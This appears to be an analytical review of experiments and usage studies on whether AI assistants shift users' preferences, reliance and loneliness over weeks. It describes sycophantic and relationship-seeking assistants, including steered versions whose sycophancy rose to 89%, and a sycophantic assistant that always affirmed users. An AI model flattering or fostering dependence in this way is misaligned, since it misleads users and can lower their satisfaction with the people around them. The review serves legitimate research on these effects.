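People may also start to resist once they notice a pattern. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports this effect, and some of Salvi and colleagues' readers gave up their books after learning about the sponsorship. But people have to notice bias to resist it, and fewer than a quarter of the readers who talked to a persuasive chatbot without labels reported any. Repetition could also make persuasion stronger. *The "multiple exposure effect" (MEE)* reports increasingly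 large shifts when people see similarly biased content several times.

The calculation also assumes that every conversation pushes the same way. In the experiments, researchers chose the topic and usually the direction, whereas Joan chooses what to ask about. She may discuss prices on Monday and her sister on Tuesday, and a sycophantic assistant will support whatever she thinks that day. If the monthly 10-point pushes alternated in direction, she would end up swinging between about 7 points above and 7 points below her starting point. An assistant that always favoured agreeable replies would push more consistently, because its style would be the same whatever the topic.

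Repeated conversations could test these assumptions directly. *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) followed 770 Italians who each debated one topic, such as climate change, with the same model once a week for four weeks. After each session, participants rated how much their opinion had changed. Because everyone talked to a model, there is no comparison group to show how much opinions would have drifted anyway. Only 29% of the people who registered are in the final data, and those willing to finish four debates with a chatbot may differ from those who quit.

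## Trials that vary how the assistant behaves

The weekly debates in Italy had no comparison group. Researchers can create one by giving everyone an assistant and randomising only how it behaves. Over the following weeks, people in every group get better at writing prompts, grow used to the survey questions and see the same news. These influences affect the groups about equally, so they cancel out when researchers subtract one group's change from another's.

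Suppose a trial compares a warm assistant with a plain one, and asks people before and after how much they want a chatbot's company. Their answers can change through user learning (L), through a preference shift (P), and through natural drift together with practice at answering surveys (D). If 1 marks the warm group and 2 the plain group, the difference between their changes is

(L₁ + P₁ + D) − (L₂ + P₂ + D) = (L₁ − L₂) + (P₁ − P₂)

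D cancels, and so does general familiarity with chatbots, because it adds the same amount to L₁ and L₂. Anything users learn from only one of the assistants remains in the result. If Joan can discover that a chatbot can be good company on a slow evening by using the warm assistant but not the plain one, the trial will count her discovery as an effect of warmth.

A trial that compares two assistants cannot detect a preference shift that both cause equally. If each made people 10 points keener on a chatbot's company, the trial would show no difference between them. It therefore cannot show how using either assistant compares with using none.

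*Long-term Measurements* (2026), a review of methods for studying people and AI over time, says that randomised trials isolate the effect of a particular behaviour, such as sycophancy. It also lists their usual weaknesses: the trials are short, people drop out because of the scheduled sessions, and participants may act differently when they know that researchers are logging their chats.

An experiment on a live product can run without the schedule. *AI Persona, Service Consumption, and User Intent Entropy* (2026) describes an experiment in December 2025 in which the chatbot platform Agnes AI randomly gave 9,586 new users either a warm persona or a concise, task-focused one for 18 days. But the personas also differed in identity, tone, vocabulary, interaction strategy and handling of conflict, so any difference in users' behaviour could not be attributed to warmth alone.

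### Four weeks with a warmer or colder assistant

Kirk and colleagues controlled warmth more precisely, by changing the model's internal activity. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, which it transforms layer by layer before it picks the next word. The researchers trained a "steering vector", another list of numbers that can be added to these, on almost 16,000 examples, each pairing a relationship-seeking reply with a distant one. Adding the vector at one layer of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B made replies warmer and more likely to include claims of feelings, while subtracting it made them colder and more formal. The researchers multiplied the vector by −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1 to produce five versions of the same assistant.

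Written instructions would have been simpler than steering, but users can override them more easily. When simulated users asked for a different style halfway through a conversation, models that relied on instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale, while the steered model shifted by less than a quarter of a point. The vector also changed sycophancy, not only warmth. As steering strength increased from −1.5 to 1.5, a slightly wider range than the trial used, the model's sycophancy scores rose from 37% to 89%, so some of the trial's effects may come from the model agreeing with users more.

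In spring 2025, 2,028 British adults joined the main trial. They talked to their assigned version of the assistant for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomised whether people discussed personal matters or British policy, and whether the assistant remembered earlier conversations. About 91% of those who started treatment completed the final session, and dropout did not differ between groups. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, a 28-day ChatGPT trial, also randomised conversation topic.

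The table compares the two relationship-seeking versions with the two relationship-avoiding ones. All the answers are on scales from 0 to 100.

| Question | Relationship-seeking minus relationship-avoiding | How the gap changed over the month |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How engaging was it? | +7.4 | Fell from 11 to 4 |
| How helpful was it? | +0.2, not significant | No significant change |
| Did you feel that it understood you? | +10.3 | Shrank |
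| Are you sad that this week's conversations are over? | +6.0 | Grew |
| Is it more like a friend than a tool? | +14.5 | No significant change |
| How likely are you to seek AI companionship in future? | +5.8 | Asked only at the start and end |

People rated the relationship-seeking versions 0.17 points less engaging with each session, and the relationship-avoiding versions 0.19 points more engaging. Slightly more than half of the narrowing in the gap between them therefore came from rising ratings of the relationship-avoiding versions.

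The moderately warm version, at 0.5, produced the most engagement, attachment and intention to seek AI companionship. The warmest version put some people off.

### Liking and wanting

Kirk and colleagues treat engagingness and likeability as measures of liking. Their main measure of wanting is separation distress, which they assess with the weekly question about sadness. It rose by an average of 1.9 points a week, and by about 0.9 points a week more with the relationship-seeking versions than with the relationship-avoiding ones. The 0.9 figure follows from their estimate of 0.61 points per unit of steering strength, which was only just statistically significant (p = 0.045).

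Most of the rise came in the last week, when participants were about to lose both the assistant and some easy work at £12 an hour. Losing the pay could have made every group sadder, but it can't easily explain why the gap between the groups grew.

The researchers also collected behavioural evidence. At the end, they told participants that the servers would shut down and offered them a chance to say goodbye to the assistant. Pay was fixed, so participants earned nothing for the extra time this took, but 44% said goodbye. Goodbye rates did not differ significantly on average between the relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding versions, partly because many users of the coldest version said goodbye. Nearly 16% of those people felt worse about the assistant afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% for the other versions.

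Intention to seek AI companionship may be the most important outcome because it concerns AI in general, not only the assistant in the trial. The 5.8-point gap between the warm and cold groups has a 95% confidence interval of 3.2 to 8.5, after adjusting for people's initial answers. This comparison doesn't show how much the warm assistants raised this intention and how much the cold ones lowered it. Talking about personal matters instead of policy made a larger difference, 7.5 points.

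Kirk and colleagues ran a separate study in which 1,506 people had only one session and answered the question about companionship a month later. The gap between the warm and cold versions was 1.3 points and not statistically significant.

This comparison doesn't establish that repetition made the difference. The researchers randomised people to versions within each study, but not to one study or the other. The month-long group also answered on the day of their final conversation, while the single-session group answered weeks after theirs. Much of a chatbot's effect on opinions fades within weeks, so the delay alone might explain a good part of the contrast. A later follow-up of the month-long group would have helped to separate the effects of delay and repetition.

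The goodbye task allows a fairer comparison in this respect, because both groups did it straight after a conversation. The odds of a goodbye were twice as high after a month as after one session, which implies a one-session rate of roughly 28%. People still weren't randomly assigned to one study or the other.

Using a warm assistant for four weeks did not improve wellbeing. The effect on a combined measure of depression, anxiety and general wellbeing was zero, with a confidence interval of ±0.05 standard deviations. The estimated effect on loneliness and social connection was 0.04 standard deviations, which is also consistent with zero. Warm assistants improved people's mood by 2.5 points more than cold ones immediately after a conversation, but that benefit faded over the month.

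### Who wanted it more while liking it less?

These are averages, so the people who came to like the assistant less may not be the same people who came to want it more. Kirk and colleagues therefore estimated a trend in liking and a trend in wanting for each person, then grouped people by the directions of their two trends.

| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Liking rose | 45.2% | 13.8% |
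| Liking fell | 23.0% | 18.1% |

The researchers worry about the 23% of participants who wanted the assistant more while liking it less, and they describe this pattern as a signal of dependency. But the figure is less striking given how common each trend was. Wanting rose for 68% of participants and liking fell for 41%, so about 28% would show both if the trends were unrelated. The actual figure is lower, which means liking and wanting tended to move together. The sorting also ignores the size of a trend, so a person whose liking fell slightly counts the same as one whose liking fell a lot.

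The randomised comparison is more informative. The researchers estimate that for every 23 people who use a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, one more will show the pattern. Together with their odds ratio of 1.28, this implies rates of about 25% with the relationship-seeking version and 21% with the relationship-avoiding one, so the pattern was common even with the latter. The rate was about 27% when people used relationship-seeking versions for personal conversations, compared with 18% when they used relationship-avoiding versions for policy debates.

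Neither figure is a rate of addiction. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a review of 12 studies of robots and chatbots, none of which showed true attachment or a distinct addiction. In attachment theory, distress at separation is one of four signs of a bond, along with wanting to stay close, turning to the other for comfort, and using them as a secure base from which to explore the world. Problematic use is much more serious than feeling sad on a Friday that the week's chats are over, and involves problems such as losing control of a habit or letting it crowd out the rest of life.

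### An assistant that always takes the user's side

Warmth and agreement often occur together, but a developer can separate them. Ibrahim and colleagues did this in their choice experiment by giving the sycophantic, neutral and challenging versions of GPT-4o the same instructions on tone and style. For the neutral version, the model removed any remaining affirming language in a second pass.

Three short experiments came first. In one, 228 people described a personal problem and imagined taking it either to someone close or to an AI system. Those who imagined someone close attached much more importance to understanding and reassurance, but both groups valued practical information about equally. In the next, 391 people discussed a problem with the sycophantic or the neutral version. The sycophantic version scored higher on understanding and reassurance but no higher on information, so it supplied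 what people look for mainly in friends.

Another 592 people had one such conversation, then imagined discussing the same problem with a particular friend, partner or relative. After the sycophantic version, they expected to need slightly more effort to make that person understand (0.18 standard deviations). They also felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough (0.26 standard deviations).

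The main trial followed 1,364 American adults for three weeks. Participants in three groups each had 12 conversations with an assistant about personal matters, and a fourth group had none. The researchers picked topics in which people were considering something unwise, such as neglecting sleep or refusing to help someone, because affirmation could do the most harm there. This was a sensible way to look for harm, but it probably made the effects larger than they would be in a typical week of use.

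| Outcome, on 7-point scales | Sycophantic compared with neutral |
| --- | --- |
| Gap between turning to the AI and to close others for advice | 0.37 points narrower (0.19 standard deviations) |
| Satisfaction with real-world social interactions | 5.51 compared with 5.70 |
| Gap between feeling understood by the AI and by people | 0.13 compared with 0.56 |
| Time spent with others | No significant difference |

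An effect of 0.19 standard deviations is small. If we picked one user from each group at random, there would be about a 55% chance that the user of the sycophantic version was more inclined towards their AI than the other user was.

The gap narrowed in the first week and stayed at that level through the third. If affirmation had been slowly changing people's preferences, the gap should have kept narrowing, so the effect looks more like a reaction to the assistant itself. The question also asked about the participant's own chatbot, and someone who finds theirs unusually understanding has a good reason to consult it more, even if they value being understood no more than before.

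The result for social satisfaction is harder to explain in this way because it concerns other people, not the assistant. Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether affirmation turns people against the friends and relatives they discuss. In another 1,099 people, one sycophantic conversation did not make them blame the other person more. They suggest instead that the assistant raised the standard by which people judge company. In support of this, the lower satisfaction went along with the narrower gap between feeling understood by the AI and by people. But nobody randomised how understood people felt, so other differences between participants could produce the same association.

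It is also unclear whether the sycophantic assistant lowered people's satisfaction or the neutral one raised it by helping them sort out their relationships. People without an assistant completed only the opening and closing surveys, so they can't serve as a comparison for the outcomes measured weekly. The sycophantic assistant gave more self-focused advice, which would fit either explanation.

### When the chatbot remembers

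In *Tailored to you*, researchers at Google DeepMind varied how much a chatbot knew about its user. For five days, 992 people spent 15 to 20 minutes a day talking to the chatbot about their relationships. One group's chatbot started afresh each day. A second group's chatbot had summaries of the earlier conversations, and a third group's had a profile based on a long survey about the user's life, values and personality.

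Personalisation did not affect how close people felt to the chatbot or how much they regretted sharing information. Closeness rose by 0.15 points per session on a seven-point scale, or about 0.6 points from the first day to the last, whether or not the chatbot knew anything about the user. Kirk and colleagues also found that memory mostly had no effect, even though their participants clearly noticed it.

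The DeepMind researchers conclude that repeated exposure matters more than personalisation. This is probably true, but they randomised personalisation and not exposure, since everyone had five sessions. The rise over the week therefore includes learning, practice with the survey and anything else that changes in five days. People also became more accepting of others seeking care or friendship from AI, by a little under half a point, and that change has the same limitation.

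The study's most worrying result was that, after five days, people with the forgetful chatbot were less comfortable asking humans for advice than asking the chatbot. On a seven-point scale, the difference was 0.62 points for a friend, 0.66 for an expert and 1.26 for an acquaintance. The researchers interpret this as a loss of comfort with human advisers.

The figures do not establish a loss because they compare humans with the chatbot rather than the end of the week with the start. The researchers adjusted for people's earlier answers, but the adjustment removes only 55% of any difference that already existed. If someone was 1.4 points less comfortable asking friends than asking chatbots at both dates, the adjusted difference would still be 1.4 × 0.45, or about 0.6 points. Comparing the average answer about friends before and after would be a more direct test.

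The wording of the question about AI also changed. At the start it referred to chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, and at the end to the chatbot the person had just used for five days. Most people are more comfortable with an adviser they know.

One part of this result does come from a randomised comparison. The difference between experts and the chatbot was 0.30 points smaller for people whose chatbot had their survey profile than for people whose chatbot had no memory. The researchers can only guess why, but they suggest that a chatbot with a profile of its user seems more like a machine, and so less like a substitute for a human adviser.

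### What user learning can explain

Some of the findings from the three trials are just what we would expect from people getting to know an assistant. Others are not.

| Finding | How well user learning explains it |
| --- | --- |
| Ratings of usefulness rose over five days | Well. People learned what to ask for. |
| People turned more readily to a sycophantic assistant | Well. They found out quickly that it made them feel understood. |
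| Warm assistants became less engaging | Fairly well. People may have realised that the assistant was warm about everything. |
| Plain assistants became more engaging | Partly. People may have become better at using them, but helpfulness ratings did not gain on those of warm assistants. |
| Intention to seek AI companionship was higher after a warm assistant | Partly. Only people with a warm assistant could learn what its company was like. |
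| Sadness at the end of the week grew faster with a warm assistant | Poorly. The assistant was no more helpful, and people felt less understood as the weeks passed. |
| Satisfaction with other people was lower with a sycophantic assistant | Poorly. Practice with a chatbot reveals little about one's friends. |

The finding on companionship is the hardest to classify. It could reflect user learning, since a person who had never talked to an AI about their troubles might try it for a month, find it comforting and plan to do it again. But 33% of participants had already used AI for company or emotional support in the past year, and participants felt less understood as the month went on, particularly with the warm versions. If they were simply learning what AI company is like, that should have made them less keen on it.

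Participants' beliefs may have changed too. Kirk and colleagues report that people who had used a relationship-seeking version gave answers 4.9 points higher when asked whether AI is really conscious. Someone who thinks a chatbot has feelings has an extra reason to seek its company, and might lose interest if persuaded otherwise. Seeking its company for that reason would reflect a changed belief rather than user learning (a gain in knowledge) or a preference shift.

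Lower satisfaction with friends could be a response shift. A participant might enjoy dinner with a friend as much as before, but rate it a 5 instead of a 6 because a patient chatbot has raised their standard for a 6. Time spent with others did not change, which is consistent with a response shift. It is also consistent with a real change in what people want from company, since three weeks may be too short to rearrange a social life.

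### Did users become easier to please?

The warm assistant's advantage in engagingness fell from 11 points to 4. The simplest form of the easier-to-please hypothesis predicts that it would grow, because people who use a warm assistant would come to like warmth more. If the advantage had kept shrinking at the same rate, it would have disappeared in the seventh week, although trends like this often slow down.

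The appeal of agreement may last longer than the appeal of warmth. In a single exposure, Cheng and colleagues found that people rated sycophantic replies about 9% higher in quality. In the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, the sycophantic assistant continued to make people feel better and seem more helpful than the neutral one. People also felt more understood over time, and this feeling grew faster with the sycophantic version. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, the feeling of being understood declined with every version. The two trials used different models, questions and schedules, so it is unclear which difference explains the contrasting results.

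Even a growing appetite for agreement would not confirm the hypothesis, because each person in both trials rated only the assistant they had. To detect a preference shift, the researchers would have had to show both groups the same replies. Kirk and colleagues came close to measuring a shift when they asked everyone, before the trial, whether their ideal assistant would be warm or cold, sociable or unsociable, and more like a friend or a tool. They used the answers to sort people into enthusiasts and sceptics, but do not report asking the questions again. Repeating them after four weeks would have shown whether the randomised groups now wanted different things.

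Neither team measured which kind of reply is easier to supply, and all five levels of warmth cost the same to run. If plain replies turned out to be cheaper, the people who had become easier to please would be those who grew to like the plain assistants, and this would have nothing to do with warmth.

The evidence fits somewhat better with a different version of the hypothesis, in which assistants might increase the demand for AI contact without making any particular reply more satisfying. In that case, a developer's choice of metric matters a great deal. Ratings from first conversations would overestimate the appeal of warmth almost threefold. Ratings from the fourth week would correct most of that error but still favour the warm assistant by 4 points. A developer who tracked continued use could also be rewarded for the sadness and the plans for future companionship. All these metrics would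 probably favour the moderately warm version, and Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was already more than halfway from an unsteered Llama to that version.

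## Trials that vary whether and for what people use an assistant

An assistant might make people want more contact with AI, whatever its manner. Researchers can test this by varying what people use an assistant for, or by taking it away. OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran a 28-day trial of ChatGPT that varied the topic of conversation. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reported the trial's effects on wellbeing. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* used the same trial to study whether people would rather confide in AI or in a human.

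Participants talked to ChatGPT by text or voice for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned some people to get a personal prompt each day, such as reflecting on what they were most grateful for. Others got a non-personal prompt, such as discussing how historical events had shaped technology, and the rest could talk about anything.

On the first and last days, participants said whether they would choose a chatbot, a human or both for various activities, including talking about personal issues. Overall, the share choosing a chatbot for personal issues rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, and the share choosing a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%.

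| Assigned topic | Chose AI, day 1 | Chose AI, day 28 | Chose a human, day 1 | Chose a human, day 28 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% | 82.6% | 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% | 34.4% | 80.5% | 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% | 83.1% | 81.6% |

Everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, so the overall change is only a before-and-after comparison. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that holidays or the season could have affected their wellbeing results, and people's attitudes to AI could also have drifted during the month.

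The comparison between topics is more informative. People with non-personal prompts used the same app and answered the same surveys over the same month, but the share of them choosing AI fell slightly. The share choosing AI rose by 12.8 percentage points more in the personal group than in the non-personal group, and the share choosing a human fell by 8.8 points more. Daily use alone doesn't seem to make people want to confide in ChatGPT, but talking to it about personal matters might. These differences could understate the effect of personal conversations, since some of the "non-personal" prompts were about noisy neighbours and unwanted invitations.

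### Why the groups differed on the first day

Before the conversations could have had much effect, 31.6% of the personal group chose AI for personal issues, compared with 20.2% of the non-personal group. If the three groups were equally large, random assignment would produce differences this big only about four times in 1,000. Chance could still explain them, especially in a trial with many survey questions, but other explanations are also plausible.

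One problem is dropout. The researchers enrolled 2,539 people and analysed 981. They excluded 644 for missing daily tasks, 535 for missing the first or last survey, and 113 for using the chatbot too little or not at all. Others missed weekly surveys, used text when they should have used voice, or withdrew. Many of these exclusions depended on what people did after they were assigned a topic.

People who dislike telling a machine about their troubles might start skipping days if given personal prompts, but not if given non-personal tasks such as planning a trip to Paris with ChatGPT. Those who remained in the personal group would then have been unusually open to AI from the start, as the first-day figures suggest. Comparing the first-day answers of those who left and those who stayed, topic by topic, would show whether this happened.

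Timing could also have contributed if some participants knew their topic when they answered the first survey, because the assignment could have influenced their answers.

The researchers adjusted for these differences by comparing people who had given the same answer on the first day. After that, the odds of choosing AI at the end were about three times as high in the personal group as in the non-personal group. The adjustment removes much of the personal group's head start, but one yes-or-no answer is a crude measure of openness to AI, because two people who left the chatbot box unticked might have felt very differently about chatbots.

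The adjustment also can't correct for dropout that depends on how people's preferences are changing. Suppose two people in the personal group both prefer a human at first. One comes to like ChatGPT and finishes the trial, while the other finds the conversations creepy and quits. Only the first appears in the results. If everyone who left had kept their original view, and the groups lost similar shares of people, the 12.8-point difference would shrink to about 5 points among everyone enrolled. It would be smaller still if many people in the personal group had left because they had stopped liking AI.

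### Learning what it is like to confide in AI

As in the trial of warm and cold assistants, a difference between the groups could come from user learning even if the randomisation was perfect, because people who spent the month discussing gardening had little chance to find out how well ChatGPT responds when someone confides in it.

Two short experiments in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* help show how much people learn from a single conversation. Participants recalled a recent emotional experience and said whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or with another participant. The researchers then randomly assigned them a partner for a five-minute text chat, regardless of their choice. The AI was GPT-4o in one experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in the other. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to an AI chose an AI for next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had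 talked to a human.

This looks like a large effect of talking to AI, but the 944 participants' original choices suggest otherwise:

| Partner in the chat | Chose AI before | Chose AI for next time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI | 67.7% | 70.1% |
| Another participant | 62.2% | 45.5% |

Talking to another participant reduced the share who chose AI by almost 17 percentage points, while talking to an AI hardly changed it, so most of the gap between the two groups came from people favoring humans more after talking to one. The before-and-after comparison is imperfect because the first question offered "another participant" and the second "a human stranger". If the word "stranger" put people off, the table overstates the effect of the AI chat and understates that of the human chat.

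After talking to an AI for five minutes, participants rated its emotional support 1.07 points higher on a seven-point scale than they had expected. This is a large change (Cohen's d = 0.91, meaning that the average change was 0.91 times the standard deviation of individual changes). After talking to a human for five minutes, participants rated their partner 1.23 points less judgmental than they had expected, which could explain why so many switched to humans.

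These beliefs had also predicted people's original choices. Based on the paper's statistical model of those choices, the new beliefs about AI should have more than doubled the odds of choosing it, but the odds rose by about 12%. The model describes differences between people, which may not match changes within one person, and participants may have rated a partner generously right after a chat. Still, the beliefs changed by more than enough to explain the shift towards AI without any change in preference.

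The 28-day trial also hints that people were learning what emotional conversations with AI were like, rather than developing a taste for them. About 43% of conversations in the personal group involved emotional support, compared with about 10% in the open-ended group. Yet the share choosing AI rose by 11.6 points in the personal group and by almost as much, 9.5 points, in the open-ended group. The difference should have been much larger if each emotional conversation strengthened a taste for confiding in AI. The similar rises make more sense if people needed only a few such conversations to find out what they were like. This evidence is weak because people in the open-ended group chose when to bring up their problems and may have picked the occasions when ChatGPT was most useful.

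A future trial could test this by giving everyone the same few personal conversations just before the final survey. Any remaining difference between the groups could be a preference shift or could reflect things people learn only over a month.

The study also found that how often ChatGPT validated the user's feelings was among the conversation features that best predicted a later choice of AI. But people who describe more feelings give ChatGPT more to validate, so this doesn't show that validation changed anyone's preference.

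### Did people come to need the chatbot?

The 28-day trial measured emotional dependence, which is different from choosing AI for a particular purpose, with statements such as one about being unable to bear losing the chatbot. After the first week, the average score was 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5, so few participants felt emotionally dependent. The trial had no earlier measurement, so it could not have detected an increase during the first week.

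Fang and colleagues report that personal conversations led to slightly less dependence than open-ended ones (p = 0.004). But their analysis seems to count each participant five times, since they list 4,896 degrees of freedom (roughly the number of independent observations) for 981 people. If so, the standard errors are too small by a factor of about 2.2, and correcting them would leave the difference well short of statistical significance. In another model in the same paper, which allows for repeated answers from the same person, topic has no significant effect on dependence.

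Heavier users were lonelier and more dependent, but participants chose how long to chat beyond the daily minimum, so the link may exist because lonely people talk to ChatGPT more. OpenAI's analysis of its heavy users has the same problem.

A smaller study, *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (Chandra, Hernandez and colleagues, 2025), compared 89 people who used one of four assistants for social and emotional purposes for at least 10 minutes a day with 60 who used AI and the internet as they normally would. After five weeks, both groups rated how their comfort with using AI had changed, from −2 (much less comfortable) to 2 (much more comfortable).

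| Purpose | Encouraged to use AI for personal matters | Usual use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Personal struggles or reflection | 0.45 | 0.07 |
| Stress about work, study or money | 0.58 | 0.17 |
| Help with social situations | 0.64 | 0.08 |
| Friendship or a deep emotional bond | −0.21 | −0.15 |

People became more comfortable asking an assistant for help, but no more interested in befriending it. Learning would explain this pattern well. The group encouraged to use AI also came to see it as much more empathetic, and some said they had expected it to have little or no emotional intelligence. Their dependence on AI did not increase more than that of the usual-use group.

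In the study, attachment to AI rose by 33 percentage points more in the group encouraged to use it (confidence interval 2 to 64). This figure compares average percentage changes in ratings, so moving from 1 to 2 on the five-point scale counts as a 100% increase, while moving from 4 to 5 counts as 25%. The groups also answered different questions, with one rating its assigned assistant and the other rating AI in general.

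### Taking the assistant away

Soon few people will be new to AI assistants when they join a trial, so researchers have started paying existing users to stop. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 American ChatGPT users and randomly assigned them to give up AI assistants for 14 days or one day. The researchers used a browser extension to block 36 AI services and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices.

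Most participants used AI mainly for practical tasks, and only 3.2% of the collected conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection. Even so, loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group than in the one-day group. People in the 14-day group also met more people in person. Some described asking relatives for recipes, or brainstorming with colleagues, when they would otherwise have asked an assistant.

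Two weeks after people could use AI again, the 14-day group was still less lonely than the one-day group, by 0.16 standard deviations. These effects on self-reported loneliness are small, and participants knew how long they had gone without AI. The 14-day group was also more likely to complete the survey at the end of the intervention (about 86%, compared with 74% of the one-day group), probably because its members stood to earn $80 for staying off AI, while those in the one-day group stood to earn $5.71.

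It is less clear whether the break changed people's later use of AI:

| Measure, two weeks after the break | 14-day group compared with one-day group |
| --- | --- |
| Self-reported time using AI | 0.43 standard deviations lower |
| Self-reported intensity of use | 0.28 standard deviations lower |
| Problematic use, self-reported | 0.12 standard deviations lower, not significant |
| Time on ChatGPT, from usage data | No significant difference |
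| Messages to ChatGPT, from usage data | No significant difference |

People who had just earned $80 for avoiding AI may have wanted to report that they had cut down. They may also have used other assistants less, which ChatGPT's records would not show. Only 326 people shared those records, so the researchers could have missed a modest reduction in ChatGPT use.

Zhao and colleagues report no direct measure of how much people wanted AI after the break. Lower use would not have settled the question, because people may have learned during the break that their colleagues give good advice. Similarly, a lasting fall in loneliness could have come from people getting back into the habit of calling their friends.

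Removing an assistant also may not undo the effects of having used it. Suppose six months with an assistant had made Joan less willing to accept criticism of her prices. Two weeks without it might not restore her old preferences, and a trial like this one would then find no difference between the groups. That result would show that a short break doesn't change preferences, but the earlier months of use could still have changed them.

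The study does contain one clue about longer periods. The break reduced loneliness more among people who had started using ChatGPT earlier, while how much time they spent on it each day made no difference. We would expect this if people gradually reorganise their lives around an assistant. It could also reflect other differences between early adopters and recent users, because the study did not randomise when people started.

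### What the social-media studies measured

Economists have more directly measured how much people want to return to social media. For *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Hunt Allcott and three co-authors paid Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. They asked people before and after the break how much money they would need to stay off Facebook. People who had deactivated later used Facebook less and put a lower value on it.

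*Digital Addiction* (Allcott et al., 2022) reports an experiment that paid people for a limited period to reduce their social media use. Their use remained lower after the payments stopped. Economists regard this as a sign of habit formation, in which using something now increases the desire to use it later. Participants could also limit their own future screen time. These limits substantially reduced use, which suggests that some people had been using social media more than they thought they should.

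A trial of AI assistants could use all of these measures. Participants in the ChatGPT study had to be willing to give up AI for $40 a week, so the researchers had already asked a version of the price question. They could have asked for each person's lowest acceptable price before the break and again a few weeks after it. If the 14-day group then wanted $8 less than the one-day group for another week without AI, the longer break would have reduced how much they valued access. But screening at $40 excludes people who would need more money to stop, and they may be the most attached.

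Neither a lower price nor persistently lower use would prove that people's preferences had shifted, since they might have learned that they could manage without the product. To find out whether Joan had become less keen on flattery, researchers would still need to give her the same test pairs before and after the break.

### A companion compared with word games

Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, randomly assigned 183 people to chat with Replika, a companion chatbot, or to play word games such as Wordle. Both groups spent at least 10 minutes a day on their task for 21 days.

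Replika had no significant effect on loneliness or social health compared with the games. On days 7 and 14, its users scored about half a point higher on a five-point scale of desire to connect with others, but the difference had disappeared by day 21. The scale's questions were about whether people wanted someone to talk to, support or company "right now". They did not specify human company, so the answers could include a wish to talk to Replika.

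Four weeks after the trial ended, 65 people from each group answered a follow-up survey. Only 14 of the Replika users (22%) had kept using it, while 40 of the word-game players (62%) had kept playing. This is good evidence that three weeks with a companion chatbot will not lead most people to keep using it. But the participants had not sought out a companion, and people who download Replika because they are lonely might respond differently.

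Participants were free to stop using the product, and nobody paid them to continue. But comparing Replika with word games shows only which activity people were more likely to continue, and some may have already been playing Wordle for years. A better test of preference change would offer both groups free access to both activities after the trial. If the Replika group then chose Replika more often than the word-game group did, exposure would have increased its appeal, either by changing people's preferences or by teaching them what it was like.

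### A year of surveys

Panel surveys, which question the same people repeatedly, can cover much longer periods. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, describes a 12-month survey by Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn. It included 2,149 adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia, who could answer every four months, up to four times. All four rounds were answered by 979 of them.

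People who felt more emotionally isolated in one survey tended to report more social use of chatbots four months later. More social use also tended to precede greater isolation in the next survey, but it did not predict a decline in a broader measure of social connection. Folk and Dunn warn against firm conclusions because their analyses were exploratory.

This pattern could arise if talking to chatbots gradually weakened people's taste for human company. It could also arise if someone's friends moved away, leaving them lonelier for a year and more inclined to talk to a chatbot. Folk and Dunn asked about relocations, break-ups and other major events, but no such list can capture every change in a person's social life.

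At each date, between 26% and 30% of participants had recently used chatbots socially, and the average frequency of social use did not change significantly over the year. This is some evidence that people in general were not turning more to AI for company, although increases among some could have cancelled out decreases among others. The survey measured chatbot use but not whether people would choose a friend or a chatbot if both were equally available. Adding that question to each wave would show whether stated preferences changed before or after chatbot use did.

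## What usage logs show and what confounds them

Usage logs record every request a person makes, often for years, and most people make those requests for their own reasons, not for a study. But logs contain only requests and replies. They don't show how the person would have ranked other replies, so researchers have to infer preferences from behaviour.

### Years of donated chats

In *Bowling with ChatGPT*, Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) collected the ChatGPT histories of 300 people in the United States and four European countries, who had requested their own records from OpenAI. The 825,000 exchanges run from December 2022 to January 2026. The researchers used GPT-4o to label each exchange, for instance by whether the person treated ChatGPT as an adviser, an assistant or a companion. Most of the changes in how people used ChatGPT came after May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o.

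| Measure | Earlier | By 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Participants who treated ChatGPT as a companion at least once in a month | About 40% | Nearly 70% |
| Companion-like share of a participant's exchanges | 5.7% | 9.1% |
| Participants who disclosed personal data | 60% to 70% | Over 90% |
| Conversations in which the participant followed a suggestion from ChatGPT | 11% | Almost 50% |
| ChatGPT's messages that used human-like language | 30% | About 60% |

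The first row shows a large increase, but that measure would rise if people simply chatted more. For example, if 3% of a person's conversations include a companion-like exchange, the chance of having at least one in a month is 40% with 17 conversations and 70% with 40. The share of exchanges that are companion-like is a better measure, and it rose by only 3.4 percentage points. Role-play made up 43% of companion-like use, so much of that use may have been entertainment rather than attachment.

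In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026) studied how often people ask an assistant to settle subjective personal questions. Joan uses the assistant as an oracle if she asks whether she was wrong to shout at her sister, but not if she asks how her sister might see the quarrel. Cheng and colleagues used a language model to label about 60,000 prompts from WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, and another 8,500 prompts from 2026. In WildChat, requests to interpret people's behaviour and requests to pass judgement both became more common relative to other personal requests, but only requests for interpretation also rose significantly as a share of all prompts.

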